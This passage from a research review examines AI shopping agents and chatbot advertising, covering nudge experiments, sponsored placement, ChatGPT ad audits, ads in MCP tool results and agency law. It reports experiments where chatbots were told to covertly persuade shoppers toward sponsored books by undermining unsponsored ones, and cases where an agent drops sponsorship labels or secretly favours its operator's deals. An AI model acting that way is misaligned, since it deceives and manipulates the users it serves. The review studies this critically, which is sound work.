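Cherep and colleagues conclude that agents are more susceptible than people on every dimension, but in their own data 9 of the 17 models responded less to nudges than people did. The gap is widest for ratings and prices, where a strong response is not obviously a fault. Most users would want an agent to take the cheaper of two similar products with equal ratings. The human sample is also small, and nudges were the only factor with a statistically significant effect on people.

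Agents seem to rely too much on ratings, which Cherep and colleagues note are often a poor guide to quality. They cite a field experiment at the furniture shop Wayfair in which an extra half star raised sales by about 5%. In the mock shop, an extra tenth of a star raised a product's chance of selection from 10% to between 15% and 20%. The settings differ too much for an exact comparison, because Wayfair's customers could also look at the furniture. The mock shop's agents responded to price more like people do. A 1% price rise cut demand by roughly 1.6% to 2.2%, similar to published estimates for human shoppers.

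### Whether newer models choose better

Newer models make fewer plain mistakes, and some resist manipulation well, but they still prefer certain positions and badges. In a later version of the mock-shop experiment with Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, Besbes and colleagues again report that position effects differ between models, "Sponsored" badges lower a product's chances of being chosen, and platform endorsements raise them. More reasoning reduces position effects but not every bias. Halimeh and colleagues had agents buy groceries in a simulated shop that either preselected a product or labelled it as having the highest customer satisfaction. With more reasoning, the share of agents that kept the preselected product fell from 92% to 86%, while the share that followed the label rose from 96% to 98%.

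Some of the newest models, called "decision models", choose from a list of options without generating text, which makes them fast and cheap to run. In *Nudging Decision Models*, published in November 2026, Kaltenpoth, Bösch and colleagues ran an adapted version of the grocery experiment on three of them: Jev from TypeSafe AI, Decision-1 from Microsoft and d1 from Liquid AI. Each model made 600 shopping trips and chose between two products in six categories. Without a nudge, the models bought the target product 47% to 49% of the time. They kept it 97.5% to 99.9% of the time when it was preselected, and bought it 75% to 96% of the time when it had the satisfaction label.

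Kaltenpoth and colleagues infer from the last figure that the models choose almost at random when nothing nudges them. But each product in a pair was the target in half of the trips, so a model with consistent preferences would also have scored about 50%. The models almost always kept preselected products, but they may have done so because changing one took an extra click, not because they preferred it. In both cases, when the agent keeps the preselected product, the user gets what the shop chose.

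These models took an average of 5.8 seconds per trip and cost about a tenth of a cent per trip, at least 60 times less than the language models in the earlier experiment. An operator that runs millions of trips has a strong reason to switch to them.

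## Experiments on people shopping with a chatbot

A chatbot that promotes a sponsor matters much less if shoppers ignore it. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested whether they do. In two preregistered experiments, 2,012 American e-book readers each picked a book from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles, expecting to receive it afterwards. The average price was $7.40, but participants paid nothing. (Logistical problems later led the researchers to pay out the book's price in cash, but nobody knew this during the experiments.)

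The researchers randomly chose a fifth of the books people saw to count as sponsored, though no publisher had paid. Because the choice was random, the sponsored books should have suited people as well as the others on average. One group used a search page that listed sponsored books first. Four groups used a chatbot that also put sponsored books first and ran on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. In one chat group, the chatbot used the catalogue's own descriptions. In the other three, the researchers instructed it to persuade people to choose a sponsored book. They warned people in one of those three groups about the promotion and labelled the sponsored books. In another, they told the chatbot to hide its intent.

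After choosing, participants could keep the book or take $1 instead. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the same choice again. The detection score in the table is based on the books a participant named as promoted. It is the share of those books that were sponsored, or zero if the participant noticed no bias.

| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Noticed bias | Detection score | Kept the book | Change after reveal (points) |
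|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search, placement only | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% | 33.1% | −1.2 |
| Chat, placement only | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% | 30.3% | −3.2* |
| Chat, persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% | 37.6% | −5.2* |
| Chat, persuasion with label and warning | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% | 38.7% | −5.0* |
| Chat, concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% | 38.2% | −5.2* |

*Statistically significant at the 5% level.*

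### What changed people's choices

The two chat groups without labels or concealment saw the same layout, with sponsored books in the same place. Only the instruction to persuade differed, so the gap of 34.4 percentage points between them must come from what the chatbot wrote. The persuasion led at least 34 of every 100 shoppers to choose a sponsored book instead of something else.

Moving from a search page to a chatbot made little difference by itself. The rise from 22.4% to 26.8% was not statistically significant, although the margin of error includes an increase of up to 12.7 points. The five models did not differ significantly either, but with only about 80 people per model in each condition, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of 10 points.

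Salvi and colleagues describe persuasion by chatbot as nearly tripling the rate under traditional search. But their search page contained nothing meant to persuade shoppers, whereas real product pages are full of sales copy. No group saw slanted descriptions on an ordinary page, so the experiment can't show how much of the effect depends on conversation. Some of it probably does, because the chatbot linked sponsored books to the shopper's own tastes far more often than it did other books (a gap of 65 percentage points), and a fixed page can't tailor its descriptions to each shopper.

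The chatbot also undersold books without a sponsor. It was 55 percentage points more likely to add caveats or warnings to them than to sponsored books, and 42 points more likely to give them flat, minimal descriptions. Descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average. Outright false claims in favour of sponsored books were rare. Caveats and flat descriptions were better predictors of a shopper choosing a sponsored book than any kind of praise, but this is only a correlation, because the models chose their tactics to fit each conversation. A shopper who doubts a glowing description can look for reviews of that book, but has little reason to investigate a book that the chatbot made sound dull.

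When told to hide its intent, the chatbot wrote more even-handed descriptions and persuaded fewer people. It still persuaded far more people than placement alone did, and the share of people who noticed bias was not significantly higher than in the placement groups.

### How many people noticed

Fewer than a quarter of the people in the main persuasion group noticed any bias. Those who did were usually right about its direction, since 80% of the books they named were sponsored. In the search group, 11.7% reported bias, but only 24% of the books they named were sponsored. That is little better than guessing, so some reports of bias reflect general suspicion.

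The detection score is less informative for the group that saw labels. Salvi and colleagues conclude that nearly two in three people in this group failed to identify the promoted books, despite the warning. But the researchers asked people to name books only if they had first said the system was biased. Someone who saw every label but considered it ordinary advertising rather than bias would score zero. Among those who named books, accuracy was 87%.

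### Were the buyers worse off?

People who had heard the sales pitch kept their books about as often as everyone else. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign of conviction, because people who had only given in to pressure should have readily taken the dollar instead. The result does rule out a large loss of perceived value, since the margin of error excludes a fall of more than about 5 percentage points in the share of the main persuasion group who kept their books, compared with the search group. The main persuasion group was also about as confident as the search group that the book was a good fit, at 3.79 out of 5 compared with 3.85.

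However, most people in every group preferred $1 to the book they had just chosen, so few can have cared much about getting the right one. They also decided soon after the pitch, before reading the book. Asking them a month later whether they had read the book and liked it would be a better test.

The table understates the effect of the reveal. About 152 people in the main persuasion group had kept their book, and 26 of them, about one in six, now took the dollar instead. In the search group, 10 out of 133 did. Some may have decided that the book was a poor choice, while others may have just resented the manipulation. People in the labelled group switched about as often as those in the main persuasion group, even though they had known about the promotion from the start.

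The experiment probably understates the harm a successful pitch could do. The chatbot offered the five closest matches to each search, so a shopper steered from one to another usually lost little. The books were also free, whereas the sponsored flight in the earlier chatbot tests cost more than twice as much as the alternative, and a bad loan or insurance policy could cost far more.

For expensive purchases, though, the experiment may overstate how often persuasion works. Participants had no money at stake, and the researchers had asked them not to look up the books online. Someone about to spend $1,000 has a good reason to check. The researchers also assigned sponsorship at random. Salvi and colleagues point out that a real advertiser could target the shoppers most likely to want its product, which would make persuasion more effective. But those shoppers would also be more likely to enjoy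 what they bought. The experiment didn't test the worst case for buyers, a sponsor that pays well because its product is overpriced.

### Labels that change behaviour

People who saw the label and warning chose sponsored books 5.7 points less often, but the difference was not statistically significant. The margin of error runs from a 15.2-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase, so labels may have a moderate effect that the experiment was too small to detect. The comparison is also slightly weaker than the others because the researchers recruited the labelled group about two weeks after the unlabelled one. But even a 15-point reduction would have left 46% of people choosing a sponsored book, so the label did not undo the persuasion. In some conversations, the chatbot presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

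A notice may work better if it discloses the chatbot's instructions. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a government policy. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale among people who saw no notice, and by 13.1 points among those who saw a prominent label identifying the content as AI-generated. It rose by only 6.3 points among those who also saw the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for, its method and the order to conceal its goal.

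The AI label probably failed because people learned nothing new from it. At least 98% of people in every group knew they were talking to an AI. People did learn something new from the instructions, and they argued back more. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested the notice as a whole, so they cannot say which part of it worked. People might also stop paying attention to such notices after seeing them often.

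The two studies disagree less than they seem to. In the book experiment, persuasion added 34.4 points to the rate of sponsored choices, and the label removed about a sixth of that increase. Given the margin of error, the reduction could be as large as 44%, which is close to the halving in the policy experiment. The "Sponsored" label identified the promoted book but did not tell shoppers that the chatbot had instructions to steer them towards it, or that this could affect what it wrote about the other four. A notice that disclosed this might protect shoppers better, but it would need its own test because choosing a novel is different from judging a policy.

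### Ads inside ordinary answers

Chatbots can also show ads to people who are not shopping. For *Ads that Talk Back* (2025), Tang, Sun and colleagues built a chatbot that inferred users' interests from their messages, picked a relevant brand, and included it in its answers. For example, when a user asked for help with a portfolio website, the chatbot wrote code containing a link to LinkedIn. The 179 participants used a version with no ads, unlabelled ads or labelled ads, and did not know beforehand that it might show ads.

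According to an earlier version of the paper, *GenAI Advertising* (2024), people rated answers with unlabelled ads as more credible and helpful than answers without ads. Once they knew about the ads, they found them manipulative and intrusive. Only 51.7% noticed the disclosure, and two people clicked on it. Several questioned the chatbot instead, and one complained that it had denied being paid to advertise. Tang and colleagues therefore recommend putting ad and privacy controls in the conversation, where users already look for them.

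In *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads into its responses* (2026), an article about the study, Tang and Shin warn that chatbots could easily use covert advertising to manipulate people. The study measured what people noticed and thought, not what they bought, so it is better evidence that the ads can go unnoticed than that they manipulate people. Each combination of model and ad type had only about 30 participants, so the differences in ratings are uncertain.

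In *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined where to place an ad in a chatbot's answer. Twelve students and researchers compared versions of 258 answers that differed only in the ad's position. They liked ads before the answer least. Participants preferred labelled ads after the answer and said they would be most likely to click on them there, so that position suited both readers and advertisers. They preferred unlabelled ads late in the answer but said they would be more likely to click on an ad at the end, so the interests of readers and advertisers conflicted.

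This gives some support to the major chatbots' current practice of keeping labelled ads separate from answers. But the participants compared only ad positions, so the study does not show whether people prefer labelled ads to unlabelled ones, or would rather have no ads. They may have liked unlabelled ads inside an answer only because they wanted to read without interruption. Twelve people with university ties are also a narrow sample of chatbot users. Developers cannot easily replace human participants with language models, since even the most consistent of the eight models tested reversed about a quarter of its judgments when the researchers swapped the order of the two versions.

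Some people express worry about hidden ads when asked about them. In a survey of 48 people for *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026), over 37.5% of responses mentioned trust and objectivity, and 20.8% of participants feared misinformation about products. The survey is too small to show how common these views are in general.

### When shopping assistants help

*Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports seven field experiments at a large online retailer. In the most relevant one, about 44,600 customers asked a pre-purchase question about one of the retailer's own products. Some got a chatbot, and the others got an automatic message that no customer service was available. The chatbot raised the share who bought something from about 6.0% to 7.3% and increased total sales by 16.3%.

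Higher sales benefit the shop, but they benefit customers only if the extra purchases were worth making. The available evidence on this is mildly encouraging. Average spending per buyer did not rise, so the chatbot does not seem to have pushed people towards more expensive goods. Returns did not increase, and the share of good ratings rose by 4.5%, though this rise could be due to chance. Returns are an imperfect measure, because customers may not bother to send a cheap item back abroad.

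The comparison with no service at all also makes it easy for a chatbot to look useful. In a further test, customers who could use the chatbot and then turn to a person spent 11.5% more than those served only by people, but the result was of borderline statistical significance. Fang and colleagues could not read the conversations and acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of better information from that of persuasion. One of them worked for the retailer, and two had consulted for it.

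Their experiment with AI-written product descriptions gives clearer evidence of a benefit. Nearly half of the retailer's own products had little or no text. Adding descriptions raised sales by 2.1% and cut the return rate by 3.9%, which suggests customers better understood what they were buying.

A chatbot can also make shopping harder. In *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?*, Allu and Kagan (2026) had 362 people from New York and New Jersey choose among several thousand live events, with a chance of winning tickets. Participants searched with ordinary filters, a chatbot, or both. The researchers then measured how much money each person would accept instead of a ticket.

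| Interface | Average value of chosen event | Search time (minutes) | Satisfaction with event (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filters | $27.93 | 2.75 | 5.88 |
| Chatbot | $24.97 | 3.57 | 5.32 |
| Both | $30.44 | 2.91 | 6.04 |

People with only a chatbot took longer and were less satisfied than the other groups. They also valued their events less than people who had both tools did, but the difference between them and people who had only filters could be chance. The chatbot mainly caused problems for people who were browsing, while those looking for a particular artist, venue or team did just as well with it. Without a menu, people who were browsing had to guess what was available, and they often asked for things that weren't in the catalogue. Typing requests also seems to have tired them, since they often took one of the first suggestions. That would make the top position valuable to a sponsor,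 although placement in a chat had little effect in the book experiment.

Allu and Kagan found that newer models did no better than an old one, and they advise platforms to spend money on the interface instead. Their experiment is a poor test of this, because the models they varied only worded the replies. The same system found the events in every case, so a more capable model could not have improved the search.

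In the book experiment, people enjoyed the chatbot more than the search page. Those whose chatbot did not try to persuade them rated their experience 4.16 out of 5, compared with 3.85 for search. But they were no more confident that they had chosen the right book. An operator that tracked only how much customers liked its assistant could therefore miss that it was not helping them choose better.

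### How many people shop this way

Estimates of how many people shop with AI vary widely. Salvi and colleagues cite an estimate that about 23% of American consumers made an AI-assisted purchase in December 2025. Allu and Kagan cite a 2026 survey in which 58% were open to AI-assisted shopping but only 6% had tried it. Much of the gap may come from different definitions of assistance, since someone who asks a chatbot about phones and then buys one in a shop might or might not be counted.

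A platform's own records avoid this ambiguity but cover only one assistant. In *Shopping with a Platform AI Assistant* (2026), 6.1% of a platform's users had adopted its assistant by July 2025. Adopters were more often older and female, and they already spent more than twice as much time on the platform as other users. The people in the book experiment were more used to AI, and three-quarters of them used an AI assistant at least a few times a week. Inexperience with chatbots therefore probably doesn't explain why so few of them noticed the steering.

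## Measurements of deployed shops, chatbots and tools

The chatbot in the book experiment promoted sponsored titles because researchers told it to. Companies rarely let outsiders see the ranking formulas or system prompts of their real shops and chatbots, so researchers audit these systems by sending them many requests, recording the responses, and trying to infer how they work.

### Amazon's own brands

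Amazon ranks products for its customers and also sells its own, under brands such as Amazon Basics. Dash, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *When the Umpire is also a Player*, studied the related products that Amazon suggests on each product page. They mapped the suggestions as a network of links between products and compared the sponsored links with the ordinary ones. On several measures, the sponsored links favoured Amazon's own brands significantly more than the ordinary links did. When an Amazon brand wins a sponsored slot, any fee it pays stays within the company, although Amazon gives up what a rival would have paid.

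*Self-Preferencing at Amazon* (Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay, 2023) used data from a panel of shoppers who installed a browser extension that recorded the search results Amazon showed them. Amazon's own brands ranked higher than products with similar visible features, and this advantage was 30% to 60% as large as that of sponsored products.

A high rank does not prove that Amazon's brands were a worse buy. A shop has data that outside researchers lack, such as how often customers return a product. If Amazon's batteries do well on such measures, a ranker that only served customers would place them above products that look similar to researchers. A ranker that gave Amazon's brands a bonus could produce the same ranking.

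In a later paper, *Vertical Integration and Consumer Choice*, the same three economists used a browser extension to hide Amazon's brands from some shoppers, who mostly bought similar products instead. If the alternatives are that close, favouring Amazon's brands probably does buyers little harm, but it could still cost rival sellers a lot in lost sales.

The shop's choice matters more when the shopper hears only one option. Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, described a single product and offered to add it to the cart. In *Alexa, in you, I trust!* (2022), Dash and colleagues compared Alexa's choices with Amazon's desktop search results for 1,000 queries. In nearly 68% of cases, the desktop search ranked at least one other product above Alexa's choice. In a survey covering 30 queries where Alexa's choice differed from the top desktop result, people preferred the desktop result about 73% of the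 time. There may have been a harmless reason for Alexa's choices, such as faster delivery, but a customer who accepted the default would not have heard about the alternatives.

### What the chatbot companies promise

Qiu and Mei compared what companies officially said about advertising in their AI products as of May 2026. The table covers four of these products. AI Overviews are the AI summaries in Google's search results.

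| Product | Where ads appear | What the company says selects them |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Below the answer, on the Free and Go plans | The conversation, and for personalised ads also past chats and responses to earlier ads |
| Google AI Overviews | Above, below and, in some countries, within the summary | The same auctions and signals as Google's existing ads |
| Microsoft Copilot | Below the answer | The whole conversation in the current session |
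| Claude | Nowhere | Not applicable |

Google separates ads from answers the least, since it allows ads within the summary. It first put ads in AI Overviews on desktop in May 2025 and expanded them to eleven more countries by December, according to Maier and colleagues. Copilot keeps its ads below the answer but introduces them with what Microsoft calls an "ad voice", which explains how the ad relates to the conversation. This may help users understand why they are seeing the ad, but it also helps the ad seem relevant.

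Anthropic rules out sponsored links beside conversations with Claude, any advertiser influence on Claude's answers, and product placements that the user did not ask for. Anyone could disprove the first promise with a screenshot, but the second is much harder to check. Google has been less definite about Gemini, its chatbot app. Fortune's *OpenAI to begin putting ads in ChatGPT* (2026) noted that Google had said in January it had no current plans for ads there. By spring, Search Engine Land reported that Google had not ruled them out.

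OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. In *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), it promises that ads will not influence answers, that they will be labelled as sponsored, and that advertisers will see only totals such as views and clicks, never conversations. Users on the Free plan can opt out of ads if they accept fewer free messages a day. In March, the company reported no effect on its measures of consumer trust but did not publish the data. By the end of August, it was selling ads in Europe, India and several other markets.

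The main promises have stayed the same since February, but some details have changed. In February, OpenAI said that ads would not appear near "sensitive or regulated topics like health, mental health or politics". Its help pages now refer to "personal health" and say that some health and financial companies may advertise if they meet strict criteria. The new wording seems to allow a vitamin ad beside a general question about nutrition. *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026) reported in August that the rules had changed four times since March.

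Accounts also differ on what ChatGPT uses to pick an ad. The February announcement lists past chats among the signals, but Pogorelec (2026), in *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about*, reported at the end of August that ChatGPT used only the current conversation. The accounts may differ because OpenAI uses different settings in different countries.

### How ChatGPT picks an ad

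In its February announcement, OpenAI tells users that when several advertisers match a conversation, ChatGPT shows the most relevant one first. This description leaves out bidding. Qiu and Mei report that OpenAI's documents for advertisers describe a "relevance-weighted, second-price auction", in which relevance matters most but advertisers also bid.

OpenAI has not published its formula, but auctions of this type usually multiply each bid by a relevance score. Suppose a user asks about quiet vacuum cleaners. Seller A has a relevance of 0.9 and bids $2 per click, so it scores 1.8. Seller B has a relevance of 0.5 and bids $3, so it scores 1.5. A wins and pays about $1.67 per click (1.5 / 0.9), just enough to stay ahead of B. But if B bids more than $3.60, B wins, although A is still more relevant. Users would then see the ad with the highest score, which may not be the most useful one.

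The system that picks ChatGPT's ads is a language model. It interprets what the user wants over several messages, runs the auction and serves the ad, according to *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026). TechInformed's *OpenAI begins testing ads in ChatGPT in the US* reported OpenAI's statement that this system is separate from the model that writes the answers.

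Since May, advertisers have been able to buy ChatGPT ads themselves and pay per click, according to OpenAI's *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* (2026). Maier and colleagues put annualized income from the ads at about $100 million six weeks into the pilot. That rate had reached $1 billion by 31 August, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). The growing income increases the temptation to relax the rules.

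### Who sees the ads

Companies' descriptions of their ads need independent checks. *The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads* (2026), by Lurie, Encarnación, Friedler and Metaxa, is one of the few for ChatGPT. Three of the four researchers discussed it in an October article for Brookings, a think tank, titled *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (2026).

The researchers used sock puppets, which are fake accounts set up to behave like real users. According to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them*, they created 91 accounts to represent people from neighbourhoods with different incomes and racial make-ups. The accounts held more than 127,000 conversations based on 335 prompts and received 3,602 ads from 191 advertisers, or roughly one ad for every 35 conversations.

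All the ads were clearly separate from ChatGPT's answers, as OpenAI had promised. Most promoted a company rather than a particular product, and 57% came from retailers and information businesses.

Accounts that represented poorer neighbourhoods received more ads. The odds of seeing an ad fell by 2% for each additional $1,000 of median household income. If ads appeared in 4% of conversations for an account from a neighbourhood with a median income of $40,000, they would appear in about 1.5% at $90,000, where the odds would be 0.98<sup>50</sup>, or about 0.36, times as high. The researchers found no significant link with race, but they caution that their sample was too small to be conclusive.

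The study does not explain the income gap. Advertisers may have targeted poorer areas, OpenAI's system may have predicted more clicks there, or the accounts may have had somewhat different conversations. The result is also less certain than it looks from the number of conversations, because income varied only between the 91 accounts. Among real users the gap could be wider, since people who can afford the Plus plan see no ads.

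It is harder to say how often a typical user sees an ad. In June, *ChatGPT Shows an Ad in 1 in 8 Responses* (Robinson, 2026) reported ads in about 13% of more than 400,000 responses, with a low of 6.7% for prompts about games. A later count, *Some brands are way ahead in ChatGPT advertising*, put the rate at 72% for prompts with phrases such as "best deals" or "under $300". Both reports come from Evertune, which sells marketing software and benefits if brands think the channel is important. The estimates could still all be right, because they cover different prompts and different stages of the rollout. Ads seem to be most common when someone is about to spend money, which is also when biased advice would do the most damage.

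### When payment changes the answer

Users can ignore an ad that appears beside an unchanged answer, but they have no separate ad to ignore if payment changes the answer itself. Outsiders can observe separate ads directly by counting them, reading their labels and checking where they appear on the page. In a technical analysis of the data that ChatGPT sends to the browser, described in AI Beat's *ChatGPT ad attribution loop* (2026), the ads arrived in the same stream as the answer but as separate objects.

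None of this shows whether advertising affected the words of the answer. To find out, an auditor needs to know what the chatbot would have written without the advertiser's money. Researchers could make this comparison in the laboratory tests of sponsored recommendations because they wrote the system prompt, but outsiders can't write ChatGPT's system prompt.

Auditors could instead ask the same questions from accounts with ads and accounts that have opted out, or follow a brand before and after it starts to advertise. If ChatGPT normally recommends a brand in 20% of relevant answers, about 2,900 answers in each group would give an auditor an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 23%. That is far fewer than the 127,000 conversations in the study of ChatGPT's ads.

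The main difficulty is finding a fair comparison. A brand that starts to advertise may also launch a new product or get more press coverage, and either could lead to more recommendations. Comparing accounts with and without ads would not reveal whether OpenAI had trained the model to favour advertisers in general, because both groups would use the same model. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights raises this concern in *OpenAI's New Business Model*, and asks how users could trust a model that its developer had trained or fine-tuned to earn advertising revenue. Nothing in the published audits suggests that OpenAI has done this, but keeping its ads visibly separate is not evidence that it hasn't.

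Users can also share an ad with ChatGPT through its "Ask ChatGPT" feature and ask questions about it. If they have allowed ChatGPT to refer to their chat history, it can draw on that conversation later. In the test described earlier, models recommended a drug more often after reading a clearly labelled ad for it, so an answer about an ad could favour the advertiser even if OpenAI keeps its promise.

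The status of product listings is also unclear. OpenAI's *Commerce policies*, updated in September 2026, set out which products and merchants can appear in its shopping features. These rules are separate from those for ads, so an auditor who found every ad labelled would still have to check how ChatGPT ranks the listings.

### What makes outside audits difficult

Sock puppets give researchers control because they can make two accounts differ in only one respect. But an account with an invented history may not get the same results as a real person. Browser extensions record what real people see, but they depend on volunteers, a problem the feed experiments also had. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) notes that most audits face these problems because platforms do not cooperate and the law limits what researchers can do without their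 help.

Using fake accounts to study a platform carries a legal risk. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) explains that researchers often conceal that the accounts are fake so that the platform treats them like real ones. This makes the results more realistic, but it can also look like fraud.

The same paper describes a different approach, in which researchers pose as advertisers. In one study, they ran Facebook ads for real jobs and measured whether the platform showed the ads to some groups more than others. A similar study may now be possible on ChatGPT, because advertisers can buy ads there without going through a salesperson. If researchers placed an ad with no targeting and poorer accounts still saw it more often, OpenAI's system would be a more likely cause than the advertiser's choices. But OpenAI gives advertisers only totals, so the researchers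 would also need their own accounts to see who received the ad.

Audits also go out of date quickly. Lurie and colleagues describe their findings as the "first phase" of ChatGPT's ads, and OpenAI has since introduced ads in many more countries. Outsiders may need months to publish results from a single period, whereas an operator can test its own system every day using the full records.

### Ads in the tools that agents call

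Shopping agents get much of their information from outside tools, often through MCP, and the companies that provide these tools can put ads in the results. A chatbot that carries no ads of its own may therefore still pass on ads from its tools. *Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) reports a census of MCP tools, carried out in November 2026 to see how common such ads are.

They gathered the addresses of 332,130 MCP servers, the programs that offer tools to agents, from sources such as software registries, directories and security certificates. On 12 November they contacted each one, and 101,363 responded without requiring a password. They then queried tools that only look things up, to avoid changing data or placing orders. They used language models to help identify the ads in the results.

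Evidence of advertising appeared on 579 of the open servers, or 0.57%. Of these, 226 returned ads, while some only mentioned sponsored or affiliate content in their descriptions. Among tools that users install on their own computers, the share was 0.04%.

These figures are probably too low. The researchers could not see what servers at 159,724 of the addresses return, because those servers require a login, and about a fifth of the open servers never returned a usable result. The census counts a popular tool and an abandoned one equally, so it does not show what share of agents' searches return ads. It also gives no separate rate for shopping tools, where ads would matter most. It does show that most open MCP tools had no detectable advertising in late 2026, although the researchers identified 173 ad networks that sell or plan placements for AI agents and chatbots.

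Pouryousef and colleagues classified most of the ads, 2,954, as affiliate links, which the tool's provider may have attached to results it would have returned anyway. Only 197 ads, on nine servers, were sponsored items that the provider had added, and these can change which products the agent sees and in what order.

The researchers checked the 6,499 ads in the results for five kinds of information, which they took from American and European rules on advertising.

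| What the result told the agent | Share of ads |
|---|---|
| Who the advertiser is | 30.0% |
| That the provider has a commercial relationship with the seller | 28.7% |
| That the item is sponsored | 9.3% |
| Which items are ads and which are ordinary results | 6.5% |
| Why the tool selected the ad | 5.5% |
| None of these | 42.2% |

These percentages are calculated per ad rather than per server, so a few servers that return long lists could have a large influence on them. Still, an ad came with less than one of the five pieces of information on average, and no ad had all five.

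The destination was hidden in 64.9% of the ad links, mostly behind a redirect on the provider's own website. An agent would have to open such a link to learn which shop it led to. The researchers did not open them, because advertisers might have had to pay for the clicks. Ordinary ad blockers would not help much, since EasyList, a widely used blocklist, matched only 4.5% of the links.

Pouryousef and colleagues also tested whether ads depend on what the user asks. They sent 171 tools repeated and varied queries and measured the overlap between two sets of ads:

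overlap = ads in both sets / ads in either set

Identical queries gave almost identical ads, with an overlap of 0.94. The overlap fell by 0.42 when the topic changed, and by 0.40, to 0.54, when the topic stayed the same but the wording changed, for example to a request to buy the item online. At an overlap of 0.54, two sets of ten ads would have seven in common. Pouryousef and colleagues conclude that ads adapt to the query while the disclosure stays the same. But the test cannot separate targeted advertising from ordinary search. A shop's search tool returns different products for different words, so if every product carries an affiliate link, the links will change too.

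### How a label gets lost

Users of an MCP tool don't directly see an ad and its label, as they would on a web page. Suppose a shopping agent searches a tool for quiet vacuum cleaners under $200, and the tool returns five products, the first marked "[Sponsored]". That mark is just text in the model's context. The model might repeat it, or it might write "The best option is the first one, at $180" and leave it out. Models often left out the sponsorship in the flight-booking tests. A tool provider could therefore label every ad correctly without any user seeing a label.

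Pouryousef and colleagues measured only what the tools sent to the agent, so it is not known how often real agents drop the labels. To find out, they suggest replaying the collected results to real agents.

Their proposed remedy is a standard annotation for every paid item in an MCP result. Instead of a mark in the text, the tool would return separate data fields stating:

- that the item is sponsored
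- who the advertiser is
- why the tool selected it
- what commercial relationship lies behind it
- where the link leads

The app that runs the agent could then display this information beside the item, whatever the model wrote. The researchers want the annotation in MCP itself because tool providers seem to insert most ads on their own. They traced 54.4% of distinct ads to the tool's provider and only 4.0% to other companies' services or content. A standard that only ad networks adopted would miss most of the ads. But the split is uncertain, because 41.7% of the ads had no identifiable source and providers' own ads are the easiest to trace.

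There is some evidence that structured data works better. Ads that already used it disclosed an average of 3 of the 5 kinds of information, compared with 1.17 for ads marked in the text. Part of this gap is automatic, since the researchers counted a structured field as both a label and a separation from ordinary results. Providers that use such fields may also care more about disclosure.

The annotation would depend on providers being honest, because a provider could hide a commission by leaving the fields blank. Pouryousef and colleagues point out that apps and directories could check for this by comparing the fields with the links, many of which contain an affiliate code. That would catch careless providers, but not one that privately took money from a seller to rank the seller's product higher.

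The app's operator would also have to choose to display the label. An operator that takes a share of the commission might prefer not to, and a customer who lets an agent pay on its own may never open the screen that shows it. For such purchases, the agent would need to consider the label before buying or include it in the receipt.

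## Legal duties and court cases

A human agent who secretly takes a seller's money for a recommendation breaks a legal duty to the customer, even if the recommendation was good. A company that operates an AI shopping agent may be able to do this lawfully, because the law does not automatically treat the company or its software as the customer's agent. Customers mostly have to rely on consumer law, which forbids businesses from deceiving them but does not require businesses to put customers' interests first.

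### What a human agent owes

In law, an agency relationship begins when one person, the agent, agrees to act on behalf of another, the principal, and under the principal's control. The agent becomes a fiduciary and must act for the principal's benefit within the relationship. American law also requires agents to be competent and diligent, and to pass on information the principal would want.

Riedl and Desai, in *AI Agents and the Law*, give the example of a client who authorises an agent to spend $10,000 on 100 widgets. The agent pays $9,000, bills the client for the full $10,000 and keeps the difference. The client got the right goods at the agreed price, but the agent has still broken the duty of loyalty. A client can usually recover a secret profit like this without proving a loss, which is useful because people who never hear of a better offer can't prove that they missed one. Agents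 may keep such a payment only if they disclose it fully and the client consents.

Not everyone who helps a customer is a fiduciary. Suppose a traveller wants to fly from Boston to Lisbon. One flight costs $520, and a similar one costs $640, but the airline for the second pays a $60 commission to whoever sells the ticket.

| Role | Example | May they push the $640 flight? | Must they mention the $60? |
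|---|---|---|---|
| Fiduciary | An adviser who has agreed to act for the traveller | Only with the traveller's informed consent | Yes |
| Salesperson | The airline's own sales desk | Yes, if they don't mislead | Usually not |
| Platform | A booking site that lists both flights | It may rank that flight first | In the EU and UK, yes, if the $60 buys a higher rank |

Real travel agents can fill any of these roles. Many sell tickets on an airline's behalf, so their legal principal may be the airline even if the customer thinks of them as an adviser.

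### Why software does not inherit these duties

Riedl and Desai warn against treating an AI agent as equivalent to a human agent, because software can't agree to serve anyone and a court can't fine it. They describe a user who asks for an item under $500. The AI agent finds it at $450 and at $425, and picks the $450 offer because the company that runs the agent has a deal with that seller. A human agent who did this would have broken the duty of loyalty, but the software has done what the user literally asked, and the user may never learn about the cheaper offer.

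In *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, Stocker and Lehr (2025) use the term "shadow principals" for the developers, platforms and advertisers that may influence an agent while its user believes they alone control it. The operator is the obvious candidate for a duty of loyalty. An operator that promised to act only for its users might take one on, but it can also write terms of service that describe its product as a tool and disclaim any role as an adviser.

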